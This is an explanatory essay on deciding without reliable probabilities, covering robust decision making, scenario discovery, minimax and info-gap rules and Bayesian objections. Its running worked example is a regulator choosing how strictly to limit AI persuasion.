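The three scenarios in the regulator's table are three points in this simulation. In the severe one, *h* is 10 and *d* is 9, so having no limit costs 400 and the staged limit costs 100. In the middle one, *h* is 0.5 and *d* is 10, so the costs are 20 and 15, respectively. In the mild one, *h* is 0.

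Now let *h* and *d* each take the whole-number values from 1 to 10, which makes 100 futures. The staged limit counts as failing when it costs at least as much as the strict cap. This happens when *h* × *d* is 50 or more, which is true in 21 of the 100 futures.

This doesn't mean that the staged limit has a 21% chance of failing, because the number depends on which futures the analyst chose to include. If the analyst had varied *h* only from 1 to 5, the staged limit would have failed in 1 future out of 50.

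### Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

Describing a policy's failures is more useful than counting them. The next step, scenario discovery, is a search for a few simple conditions that separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it doesn't. Bryant (2009) explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that decision makers who know these conditions can hedge against them.

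Most analysts use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It searches for a "box", which is a set of limits on the inputs such as "*h* is at least 7 and *d* is at least 7". Uncertain Futures, a website about planning methods, describes three stages:

1. Peeling: the algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side of the box, so that failures make up a growing share of what remains.
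2. Pasting: the analyst picks one of the resulting boxes, and the algorithm loosens any limits that turned out to be unnecessary.
3. Covering: the algorithm removes the futures in that box and starts again on the rest, in case the policy also fails for a different reason.

"Patient" refers to the thin slices, which make it less likely that an early cut throws away something important.

Coverage and density measure how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. In *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, Kwakkel (2018) also considers how many inputs the box restricts, because scenarios with many conditions are hard for people to understand.

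Coverage and density usually pull against each other. These are some of the boxes for the 21 failures of the staged limit:

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 21 | 100% | 21% |
| *h* and *d* both at least 5 | 36 | 21 | 100% | 58% |
| *h* and *d* both at least 6 | 25 | 19 | 90% | 76% |
| *h* and *d* both at least 7 | 16 | 15 | 71% | 94% |
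| *h* and *d* both at least 8 | 9 | 9 | 43% | 100% |

A regulator who wants a warning that rarely misses would choose a larger box, and one who wants few false alarms would choose a smaller one. No box fits exactly, because the real boundary is curved and PRIM's boxes have straight sides. Some variants tilt the box to fit better, but "harm is at least 7 and delay is at least 7" is easier to explain to a minister than a weighted sum of harm and delay.

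EMA Workbench's software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies PRIM to 882 runs, 89 of which are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100%. But the box restricts six inputs, and its coverage is only 51%, so almost half of the cases of interest lie outside it.

For the Californian water plan, three of the six uncertain inputs mattered, and only in combination. The plan became too expensive if rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change cut water imports more than expected. If any one of these conditions was missing, the plan should do fairly well. A planner who varied one input at a time would have missed this combination.

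RAND used the same method to study terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government promised to cover insurers' largest losses from terrorism, and in 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew the programme. RAND varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of damage and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would compensate. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had found that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners. Lempert and colleagues (2013) report that almost any other assumption reversed the result.

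In the insurance study, the likelihood of an attack was one of the inputs. Robust decision making therefore allows the use of probabilities. An analyst can vary a disputed estimate like any other input and report the value at which the preferred policy changes.

A regulator of AI persuasion could ask what someone would have to believe to prefer no limit to the staged limit. If the regulator takes nine months to react, having no limit does better only when harm is below about 0.3 units a month. People who disagree on other questions can then check whether they also disagree about whether harm is below that level.

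### Revising the policy and choosing signposts

Once analysts know where a policy fails, they can try to repair it, usually by making it adaptive. An adaptive policy includes early actions, a list of things to monitor, and changes to make if those things cross a stated level. The observations that trigger a change are called signposts.

The water agency kept its early investments but planned to check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand was growing, and to act if it passed a set level. That alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Recycling more water and storing more from wet years cut them further, to 25. The agency could have removed nearly all of them by adopting every improvement at once, but judged that too difficult.

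The staged limit for AI persuasion already adapts, but too slowly in the futures where it fails. Suppose the regulator requires companies and platforms to report often enough for it to act within four months, at an extra cost of 5 units in every future. The policy then costs at most 15 + 10 × 4 = 55 units and doesn't fail in any of the 100 futures. It would still fail if harm exceeded about 11 units a month, but the original simulation didn't include such futures.

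Acting within four months requires a signpost that changes within that time. Candidates are the number of voters AI campaigns contact, the number of covert accounts platforms remove, and repeated experiments that test whether effects add up or spread to friends. The organisations that hold the first two figures may prefer not to publish them. Opinion polls would be unsuitable because ordinary ones miss small shifts and none would show whether AI had caused them.

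Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, sees this as a general difficulty with AI. A signpost has to catch most real problems early without causing too many false alarms. Where everyone involved has reasons for secrecy, it may appear only when it is already time to react. Planners then have to prepare for many futures, most of which will never happen.

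Some harms also can't be undone once the signpost appears. If a covert campaign changes the result of an election, tightening limits a month later won't reverse it. The staged limit works best against harm that builds up gradually, and it could complement a firmer rule for a short period before a vote.

### Applications to AI governance

Nobody appears to have published a full robust decision making study of AI governance. Drescher, writing in June 2026, knew of no one applying the approach to the field, and proposed software or a consultancy that would test AI policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures. An older forum post, *Rebooting AI Governance*, proposed simulating governments, companies, campaign groups and users as interacting agents, then searching for robust policies. The post describes its sketches for fairness and existential risk as rough and preliminary.

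*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists robust decision making among the techniques that companies could use to choose between releasing, delaying and restricting a model. *WhatIf* (2026) goes a little further and presents a tool that lets groups steer a simulation while it runs and question its simulated citizens, each played by a language model. Exploring futures together is only part of the method, because a full study would also have to define failure, run each policy through a large sample of futures and find out which inputs make it fail.

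The main obstacle is probably the simulation. The water agency's model used decades of measurements of rain and groundwater, but no one has measured social spread or harm per unit of shift. Drescher also warns that if several think tanks adapt the same basic simulation, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, a rough study of persuasion would cost little compared with what is at stake in the decisions, and it could show which missing measurements matter most.

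### Robust, optimal and precautionary choices

The strongest alternative to a robust policy is an optimal one, which has the lowest expected cost under a best estimate of the probabilities. Another is a precautionary policy, which in its strict form avoids any action that might cause serious and irreversible harm. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared all three on a simulated lake.

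People near the lake benefit from activities that pollute it. Beyond some level of pollution, the lake suddenly becomes eutrophic, which means that nutrients feed algae and the water loses its oxygen. The change may be permanent. Nobody knows where that level is or how the lake will respond once pollution passes it. The question is how much pollution to allow each year. This problem loosely resembles persuasion if a society can absorb a certain amount of manipulation before trust collapses, but nobody has shown that trust has such a threshold.

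Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of a robust policy. In the first, the policy gives up some performance under the best estimate to depend less on that estimate. In the second, it meets a minimum standard over a wide range of futures. In the third, it keeps options open. All three definitions led to similar choices. They also kept much of the spirit of the precautionary principle in a form that analysts could calculate, while avoiding some of its shortcomings.

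The study's main conclusion is that robust policies may be better than optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different policies to choose from. If analysts trust their best estimate, giving up performance to protect against errors in it is a waste. If there are only a few crude policies, it may be that none does reasonably well across the range of plausible futures.

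A later lake study, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, found that the policy with the best expected result under the standard assumptions did far worse on every objective when those assumptions were varied. Some loss is expected when a policy is tuned to assumptions that then change, but the size of the loss is more useful to know because it shows how much someone risks by optimising for them.

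### What the simple rules choose

The regulator's example has only three scenarios, so it can be worked by hand. Robust decision making borrows from several traditional rules for choosing between policies without probabilities.

Minimax cost means choosing the policy whose largest cost across the scenarios is smallest. Minimax regret applies the same rule to regret, which is a policy's cost in a scenario minus the lowest cost of any policy in that scenario. The lowest costs are 0, 15 and 60.

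| Policy | Regret if effects fade | Regret if they add up modestly | Regret if they spread and persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 5 | 340 |
| Staged limit | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Strict cap | 60 | 45 | 0 |

The largest regrets are 340 for no limit, 40 for the staged limit and 60 for the strict cap, so minimax regret selects the staged limit. The largest costs are 400, 100 and 60 respectively, so minimax cost selects the strict cap. Both rules exclude having no limit solely because of the severe scenario.

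Minimax cost compares policies only by their worst results. The strict cap would still rank first even if the staged limit cost nothing in the first two scenarios. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, says that choices made this way are often too conservative. Minimax regret is less extreme because it also counts the benefits that a cautious policy gives up, but its ranking can also depend on one number. If the staged limit cost more than 120 in the severe scenario instead of 100, its largest regret would exceed 60 and the strict cap would rank first. In the small simulation, this would happen if the regulator took more than 11 months to react.

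Which policies meet a minimum standard depends on where the regulator sets it. With a ceiling of 100, the staged limit and the strict cap both pass in every scenario, so the regulator can't use the standard to choose between them. With a ceiling of 60, only the cap passes in every scenario. A stricter ceiling of 50 rules out the cap, even though it is the most cautious policy, because it fails in every scenario. The other two policies pass in the first two scenarios and fail in the severe one.

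As a compromise, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst results. The strict cap scores highest if the weight on the best result is below about 44%, the staged limit if it is between about 44% and 97%, and no limit if it is higher. The weight describes how optimistic the regulator wants to be, and no experiment could show which weight is correct.

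### How an unwanted option can reverse the choice

More strangely, adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on the model. The loss from the ban is 200 in each of the first two scenarios, because people lose nearly all the model's uses. In the severe scenario the loss is only 30, because the ban also stops other abuse by the same campaigns, such as fraud.

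Hardly anyone would choose this ban. It has the highest cost in two of the three scenarios. If the middle scenario has a probability of 0.2, the ban's expected cost is higher than the strict cap's even when the severe scenario has its highest possible probability of 0.8. But including the ban changes the other policies' regrets, because it reduces the lowest cost in the severe scenario from 60 to 30.

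| Policy | Largest regret without the ban | Largest regret with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 340 | 370 |
| Staged limit | 40 | 70 |
| Strict cap | 60 | 60 |
| Total ban | – | 200 |

The staged limit's largest regret rises to 70, while the strict cap's stays at 60 because it occurs in the mild scenario. The rule now selects the strict cap, even though neither the staged limit nor the cap has changed and the regulator has learned nothing new about AI.

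This violates what decision theorists call Chernoff's condition, which says that an option worth choosing from a long menu should still be worth choosing when other options are removed. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, has students construct a case in which minimax regret violates the condition. Here, minimax regret selects the strict cap from the four policies but no longer selects it once the ban is removed.

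The reversal could matter in practice because interested parties help to choose which policies are compared. A group that wanted a strict cap could propose a ban that it didn't want, and a company that preferred the staged limit would have a reason to keep the ban out of the analysis. Minimax cost and fixed ceilings don't have this weakness, because they score each policy without comparing it with the others.

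One could defend the reversal by arguing that the ban shows a loss of 30 was achievable in the severe scenario, so the staged limit fell further short of the best achievable result than it first seemed. This argument is reasonable if the ban is a serious alternative, but much weaker if everyone agrees that no government would adopt it.

The usual way of removing hopeless options before calculating regret doesn't solve this problem. Analysts routinely remove an option if another is at least as good in every scenario and better in one. The ban stays because it does best in the severe scenario. To remove it, the regulator would have to judge the severe scenario too unlikely to justify it, which is a judgement about probability.

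A better set of policies makes the problem less serious. For example, the staged limit with faster reporting costs 15, 17 and 55 in the three scenarios. Its largest cost is below the cap's 60, and its largest regret is 15, so it is the choice under both minimax cost and minimax regret. Adding the ban to the set raises the faster limit's largest regret only to 25, and the choice doesn't change. This fits Lempert and Collins' condition that there should be enough policies to choose from. The rules gave different results for the original three policies partly because none of those policies was a good compromise. A better set doesn't guarantee agreement, though, and the faster limit depends on reports that nobody may be able to supply.

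### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also avoids probabilities but starts from a best estimate. The analyst sets a minimum standard and asks how wrong the estimate could be before a policy fails to meet it. The policy that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

In the small simulation, suppose the best estimate of harm is 0.5 units a month, the regulator takes nine months to react, and costs must stay within 50. With no limit, costs stay within 50 as long as harm is at most 1.25 units a month. With the staged limit, they stay within 50 up to about 4.4 units a month. With the strict cap, costs always exceed 50. The estimate could therefore be too low by about 3.9 units a month under the staged limit and costs would still stay within 50, compared with 0.75 under no limit.

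The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that info-gap theory searches only near the starting estimate, although it is meant for situations in which that estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose harm could be anything from 0 to 100 units a month and the estimate is 1. One policy works only when harm is below 4. Another fails only when harm is between 3 and 4. The first tolerates an error of 3 and the second an error of 2, so info-gap theory ranks the first higher, even though the second works across 99% of the range.

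Ben-Haim defends the analysis by saying that it sets no upper limit on the error and considers ever larger ones. But the analysis stops at the first failure, so it never reaches the futures beyond 4 in which the second policy works again. The objection matters less when a policy only gets worse as the error grows, as the staged limit does. It is more serious when the estimate is close to a guess, as it is for the social effects of persuasion.

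In robust decision making, analysts sample the whole range of futures without singling one out. Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared the two methods on climate policy in 2012 and reached similar but not identical recommendations.

### Whether the analysis has to decide

Defenders of robust decision making answer complaints about particular rules by saying that the analysis is meant to inform a discussion. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues say that it should support people's creativity and judgement instead of prescribing the best decision. They also think people can often agree on an action more easily than on the beliefs that would justify it. For example, one party might support faster reporting on AI campaigns because it fears manipulation, and another because it expects the reports to show that there is nothing to fear.

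On this view, the reversal caused by the ban does little harm. Officials who see all the costs side by side can notice that the ban has changed only the point of comparison, and can ignore the reversal. They can also compare the policies under several rules. If the staged limit does well under most of them and the cap does well under one, that is useful to know but doesn't settle the choice.

There is some evidence that such discussions work. Lempert and colleagues report that the water agency built a consensus on its plan among its customers, including some who doubted that the climate was changing. They also credit their study with influencing the debate on terrorism insurance, which Congress went on to renew. In both cases the analysts are reporting the success of their own work, and Congress might have renewed the programme anyway. Still, the water case shows how a plan can attract support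 from people who would never have agreed on a climate forecast. RAND has since argued that relying on predictions can damage trust between experts and the public, because rapid change is sure to surprise both.

The answer works less well for a regulator who has to set a legal limit on persuasiveness. A company that loses money because of the limit can ask why it was set at that level, and having discussed it is a weak justification. Someone also chooses the futures, the menu of policies and the definition of failure before the discussion begins. In the small simulation, letting harm go up to 10 units a month instead of 5 raised the staged limit's failures from 2% of futures to 21%. Officials will find it hard not to read those figures as probabilities, which is one reason Bayesians suspect that the method hides probabilities instead of doing without them.

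## Bayesian objections to dropping probabilities, and the replies

Bayesians think that a rational person has a credence in every claim that matters to a decision, and that these credences obey the laws of probability. If they are right, a regulator who ranks policies without probabilities is either using them unknowingly or choosing inconsistently. The arguments for this view differ in strength, and some are stronger objections to particular rules, such as minimax cost, than to declining to put a number on *q*.

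### Bets that lose whatever happens

In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti each treated a credence as a betting price. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in a claim should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. If a person's prices break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can arrange a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which the person is certain to lose.

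The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. They will pay 51 cents for a bet on each that returns $1 if it wins, or $1.02 in total. Exactly one bet wins, so they lose two cents whatever happens.

The mistake can be harder to spot. Suppose an analyst gives 20% to the scenario in which the effects of AI persuasion add up modestly and 10% to the one in which they spread and persist, but only 25% to "one or the other". A bookmaker sells the analyst a £1 ticket on each scenario, for 20p and 10p, and buys a £1 ticket on "one or the other" from the analyst for 25p. The analyst is now 5p down. If either scenario happens, the analyst collects £1 on one ticket and pays out £1 on another. If neither happens, no ticket pays out. Each bet was fair by the analyst's own credences, but together they guarantee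 a loss.

Inconsistent policies can waste money in the same way, even though regulators don't deal with bookmakers. Suppose one department imposes the strict cap on new models because it fears the severe scenario. Another department thinks the same scenario is remote, so it refuses to spend 20 units on monitoring older models, which the cap doesn't cover. The monitoring would prevent a loss of 100 if effects spread and persist. Together, the two decisions cost 60, 60 and 160 in the three scenarios. The staged limit plus the monitoring would have cost 30, 35 and 120, at least 25 units less in each.

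The betting argument works only if people must be willing to take one side or the other of every bet. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls this a very strong assumption and doubts that any financier has ever felt bound by it. Someone with no clear view of the severe scenario might buy a £1 ticket on it for up to 2p, sell one for at least 50p, and refuse to trade in between. No bookmaker can make a sure profit from those two prices. The government in the example could also have avoided its loss without a value for *q*, by adding up the costs of both decisions before making either. The argument therefore shows that people who state precise credences should make them consistent with one another, but not that everyone must state them.

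### Savage's theorem

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which first appeared in 1954, started from preferences between actions instead of betting prices. Savage laid down seven conditions, or postulates, for a consistent set of preferences. Four of them are enough to turn preferences into a ranking of events by likelihood:

- Of any two policies, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and the preferences never run in a circle.
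- The choice between two policies does not depend on scenarios in which both have the same result. This is the sure-thing principle.
- The person rejects a policy if another is at least as good in every scenario and better in one.
- Someone who would rather stake a small prize on one event than on another would make the same choice with a large prize.

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

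The other postulates let us attach numbers to the ranking. Using Kaplan and Garrick's basket of 1,000 coupons, we could ask a regulator whether they would rather win a prize if the severe scenario happens or if we draw a coupon numbered 50 or lower. The number at which the regulator becomes indifferent gives *q*. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as though they were maximising expected value with one set of probabilities and one scale of value.

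The rules in robust decision making violate some of these conditions. If we add a financial crash that costs 500 under every policy as a fourth scenario in the regulator's table, the largest cost becomes 500 for all three policies, and minimax cost ranks them equally. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which a scenario with the same cost for every policy shouldn't affect the choice. Minimax regret satisfies that principle but violates the ordering condition, which is why adding a ban that nobody wanted could reverse its choice.

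Savage used the postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency" and did not expect people to follow them automatically. He felt the same discomfort when he found that he preferred action A to B, B to C, and C to A as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs.

Besides ruling out such circles, the first postulate requires a preference, or real indifference, between every pair of policies. People who say they don't know enough to compare two policies reject this requirement. Savage considered allowing some pairs to remain incomparable, which would fit the feeling of indecision better, but guessed that this approach would prove unproductive. Because his theorem assumes that every pair can be compared, it can't be used to refute people who think the evidence leaves some comparisons open.

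### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, tested the sure-thing principle with an imaginary urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person chooses first between bets A and B in the table below, then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
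| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D. If the ball is not yellow, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. According to the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

No set of probabilities is consistent with the usual choices. Preferring A to B would mean that red is more likely than black, but preferring D to C would mean that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and so that black is more likely than red.

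Ellsberg relied mainly on informal questioning, but also cited a similar experiment by John Chipman with much the same result. The people who broke the principle included experienced theorists who had previously accepted it. Many of them, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, kept to their choices after seeing that these conflicted with the principle. Others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms.

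Ellsberg suggested that people consider how much they trust their estimates as well as the estimates themselves. A bet's value might then be a weighted average of its expected payoff under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected payoff under any reasonable estimate. If the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour and gets a weight of one quarter, A is worth $33 and B $8, while C is worth $42 and D $67. The person therefore prefers A to B and D to C, which are the usual choices. If a sample from the urn raises the weight to three quarters, B rises to $25 and C to $58, so the unknown proportions matter less.

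A Bayesian would object that this counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already allows for them. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person replying that they would act on their best estimate if only pennies were at stake, but would want to know how badly it could fail when the stakes are high.

This caution is hard to defend if it has no limit. The philosopher Dominic Roser, quoted in the forum post *Risk and uncertainty*, compares an urn in which exactly 1% of the tickets win with an urn whose winning share is unknown. A person who always avoids unknown probabilities would have to choose the 1% urn. Ellsberg's rule doesn't have to lead to this choice, because it weighs caution against expected payoff. Many people Ellsberg questioned still preferred the known urn when its winning share fell slightly, to 49%, but he expected them to switch if it fell far enough.

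The strict cap in the regulator's example resembles the bet on red because its expected cost is 60 whatever *q* is. A regulator could prefer it for that reason without believing that the severe scenario is likely. Ellsberg argued that a considered choice isn't foolish just because it breaks an attractive axiom, but he did not claim to have proved that such a preference is rational.

### Small worlds

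Savage recognized that people could not apply his own theory without restriction, because they would have to list every possible plan for the rest of their lives and every state the world might be in, and then choose one plan now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way. People instead confine their attention to a "small world", a problem simple enough to think through every combination of action and circumstance. Savage admitted that he could not give criteria for choosing a small world.

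Binmore treats this as a strict limit on where the theory applies, and accuses modern Bayesians of ignoring it. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son also says that his father meant the axioms to identify optimal choices only in small worlds. Savage was slightly more hopeful in the original passage, because he thought people have plenty of practice at reducing problems to a manageable size and largely agree on how to do it.

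Savage dealt with an overlooked question by adding states to the list, which works as long as someone thinks of the question. For example, a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil an omelette can distinguish four states instead of two, by combining whether the egg is rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette.

Binmore argues that people who encounter a possibility they had never considered may need to rethink their beliefs from the start instead of updating them by Bayes' rule. In research on AI persuasion, this could happen if researchers discovered that opinions spread in a way no model had included.

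The regulator's table is a small world, so the theory fits it well. An analyst who works out *q* for the table and then uses *q* for a real law has to judge separately whether disputed costs or unlisted scenarios would change the choice.

### What a choice implies about probability

Even people who reject Savage's postulates usually agree that a regulator shouldn't choose a policy if another is at least as good in every scenario and better in one. Statisticians call a policy "admissible" if no alternative beats it in this way. This modest requirement leads back to probabilities through the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. If the list of scenarios is finite and the alternatives include choosing a policy by lottery, every admissible policy has the lowest expected loss under at least one set of probabilities.

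The proof uses the trade-offs between scenarios. If no alternative can reduce an admissible policy's loss in one scenario without increasing it in another, then some set of weights on the scenarios gives that policy the lowest weighted total loss available. Once scaled to add up to 1, those weights behave exactly like probabilities.

The strict cap, for example, has the lowest expected cost only if *q* is above the break-even point of about 54%, given a probability of 0.2 for the middle scenario. Whatever the middle scenario's probability, *q* must be above about 53%. A regulator who imposes the cap is therefore acting as though the severe scenario were more likely than not. Choosing either of the other policies implies a lower *q*.

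Wald's result can also be used to identify some bad choices. Suppose an official proposes a compromise with losses of 38, 38 and 85 in the three scenarios. Its largest regret is 38, compared with 40 for the staged limit and 60 for the cap, so minimax regret selects it. But choosing between the staged limit and the cap by a fair coin toss would give average losses of 35, 37.5 and 80, which are lower than the compromise's in every scenario. So no assignment of probabilities to the scenarios makes the compromise the best choice. A government might reasonably refuse to make law by coin toss, and the theorem would then no longer rule out the compromise.

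Savage later wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. The economist Milton Friedman went further and rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event.

But the probabilities that would justify a choice needn't be what anyone believes. A regulator might choose the cap because it is easy to enforce, or because a law requires protection against the worst case. Sunstein points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't show that the dogs never face uncertainty. He also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

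The implied probability is still a useful check. If officials defend the cap by calling the severe scenario a remote possibility, the 54% figure shows that they need another reason, such as a belief that the table understates the harm.

### Equal weights and hidden priors

A prior is the probabilities a person holds before considering new evidence. Bayesians suspect that analysts who compare policies across many scenarios rely on a prior they haven't stated or defended. If a regulator adds up each policy's costs in the three scenarios and chooses the lowest total, the regulator is weighting the scenarios equally, which makes *q* one third. The average cost is 140 for no limit, about 42 for the staged limit and 60 for the cap.

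The result depends on how someone happened to divide the possibilities. Suppose an analyst replaces the severe scenario with three versions of it, in which opinions spread through friends, through news media and through other chatbots, each with the same costs as before. Equal weights on the resulting five scenarios raise *q* to 60%. The averages become 244, 65 and 60, so the cap replaces the staged limit as the best choice even though there is no new evidence. Wigley and Raper faced the same problem when they treated the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely.

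Sampling can also hide a prior. In the small simulation, the staged limit fails when monthly harm multiplied by the regulator's delay is 50 or more. If an analyst draws both quantities evenly between 1 and 10, allowing fractions, the policy fails in about 19% of futures. If the analyst draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the simulation of the persuasion chain, it fails in about 4.5%. Both methods use the same ranges but assume different probabilities within them, so neither is neutral.

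Defenders of robust decision making can reply that their main result is the set of conditions under which a policy fails. The boundary at 50 is the same however the analyst samples. This is a good defence of the boundary, but not of the claim that a policy "works in most futures", because that claim depends on the sampling. The coverage and density of the boxes in scenario discovery depend on it too.

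It is harder to argue that choosing the range involves no judgment of probability. An analyst who stops at 10 units of harm a month has either judged higher values too unlikely to include or overlooked them. Still, choosing a range commits the analyst to less than assigning a full set of probabilities does, and people who disagree about how likely each value is may agree on where the range should end.

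A Bayesian who lacks evidence and gives each scenario the same credence has the same problem as the analyst who counts scenarios. Sunstein considers equal weighting essentially arbitrary, since ignorance is no reason to think the scenarios are equally likely. To avoid this criticism, the Bayesian needs some evidence for the prior or has to show that other reasonable priors lead to the same policy.

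### When a worst-case rule is reasonable

Minimax cost selects the strict cap whether the probability of the severe scenario, *q*, is 50% or one in a billion. When *q* is 0.1%, the expected cost is 4.4 with no limit and 60 with the cap, so following the rule adds almost 56 units of expected cost to prevent a very unlikely loss. Ellsberg agreed that looking only at the worst result means ignoring the evidence people have about likelihood.

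Roser adds that the rule itself depends on probability judgements. Almost any policy could conceivably end in human extinction, so supporters of worst-case rules restrict them to "realistic" outcomes. But calling an outcome realistic means judging that it isn't highly improbable. Roser says that someone who makes that judgement and then ignores all other evidence about likelihood is like a pilot with poor eyesight who closes her eyes.

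In regulation, the worst-case rule is usually called "maximin" because it maximises the minimum benefit. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it generally a terrible idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. But he thought it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then also support removing them.

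Sunstein's later essay concentrates on cases without probabilities and builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who named three conditions that make the rule plausible:

1. The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle. He imagined one option that leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another that leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If we have no idea of the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

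Sunstein objects to this defence because caution in real policy rarely involves so little sacrifice. Removing every worst case from AI would also mean losing large gains in health, safety and income. A society that spent heavily on preventing each of many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could have nothing left for serious harms that it knows are 90% likely.

Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. For example, suppose a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A worst-case rule would ban it, but Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably risk the small loss for a chance of the large gain.

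In the regulator's example, this test clearly favours the staged limit, although a strict worst-case rule selects the cap. Moving from no limit to the staged limit reduces the worst loss from 400 to 100, while raising the loss by 10 if effects fade and lowering it by 5 if they add up modestly. Moving from the staged limit to the cap reduces the worst loss by only another 40, but raises the loss in the other scenarios by 50 or 45.

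A Bayesian can object that saving 300 units justifies a cost of 10 only if the probability of the severe scenario is above the break-even point, which is still about 2.3%. Sunstein partly accepts this. He notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability, and he thinks regulators can usually place a probability within some range. He thinks complete Knightian uncertainty is rare but real. When it involves a possible catastrophe and waiting would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable.

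### Putting a price on research

The regulator may also be able to do more research before setting a limit. With probabilities, we can calculate the most that this research could be worth. At a *q* of 1%, the mild scenario has a probability of 0.79, the middle one 0.2 and the severe one 0.01.

Without research, the best policy is no limit, with an expected cost of 4 + 400 × 0.01 = 8. With perfect information, the regulator would learn which scenario was true and then choose the cheapest policy for it. This would be no limit at a cost of 0, the staged limit at 15 or the cap at 60. Before the answer is known, the expected cost is:

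0.79 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.01 × 60 = 3.6

Perfect information is therefore worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 units. The 1% chance of avoiding an extra loss of 340 in the severe scenario contributes 3.4 units, and the 20% chance of saving 5 in the middle scenario contributes the other 1.

Real research is worth less because it can be wrong. For example, an experiment might survey the friends of people who talk to AI models and raise an alarm 80% of the time if the severe scenario is true and 10% of the time otherwise. If *q* is 1%, the chance of an alarm is 10.7%, and most alarms would be false. An alarm would raise *q* to about 7.5%, and switching to the staged limit would then save about 16 units on average. The experiment is therefore worth about 0.107 × 16, or 1.7 units, so the regulator should pay for it if it costs 1 unit but not if it costs 3.

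Savage's omelette example involves the same kind of choice. A cook who has already broken five good eggs into a bowl can break the sixth into a saucer first to see whether it is rotten, but then has to wash the saucer. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely the egg is to be rotten.

Someone who uses no probabilities can identify useful research but has trouble deciding how much to spend on it. Scenario discovery might show, for example, that the regulator's delay matters more than the number of people reached. Regret gives only an upper bound on the research's value, since perfect information could save at most 40 units for a regulator who would otherwise choose the staged limit. That bound is the same whether the chance of saving 40 units is 1% or 50%.

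This is probably the Bayesians' best practical argument, but it doesn't require a precise *q*. As *q* rises from 1% to 5%, the value of perfect information rises from 4.4 to 9.5 units. A regulator who will say only that *q* lies in that range can still reject any study that costs 12 units. Perfect information would be worth buying for 3 units anywhere in the range.

The calculation can also estimate the value of research into *q*. For the analyst who gives equal credence to a *q* of 0.1% and one of 9.9%, the best choice without further evidence is the staged limit, at an expected cost of 15.5. If the analyst could learn which value was right, the best choice would be no limit with *q* at 0.1%, at an expected cost of 4.4, and the staged limit with *q* at 9.9%, at about 19.9. These costs average about 12.2, so learning the right value is worth about 3.3 units.

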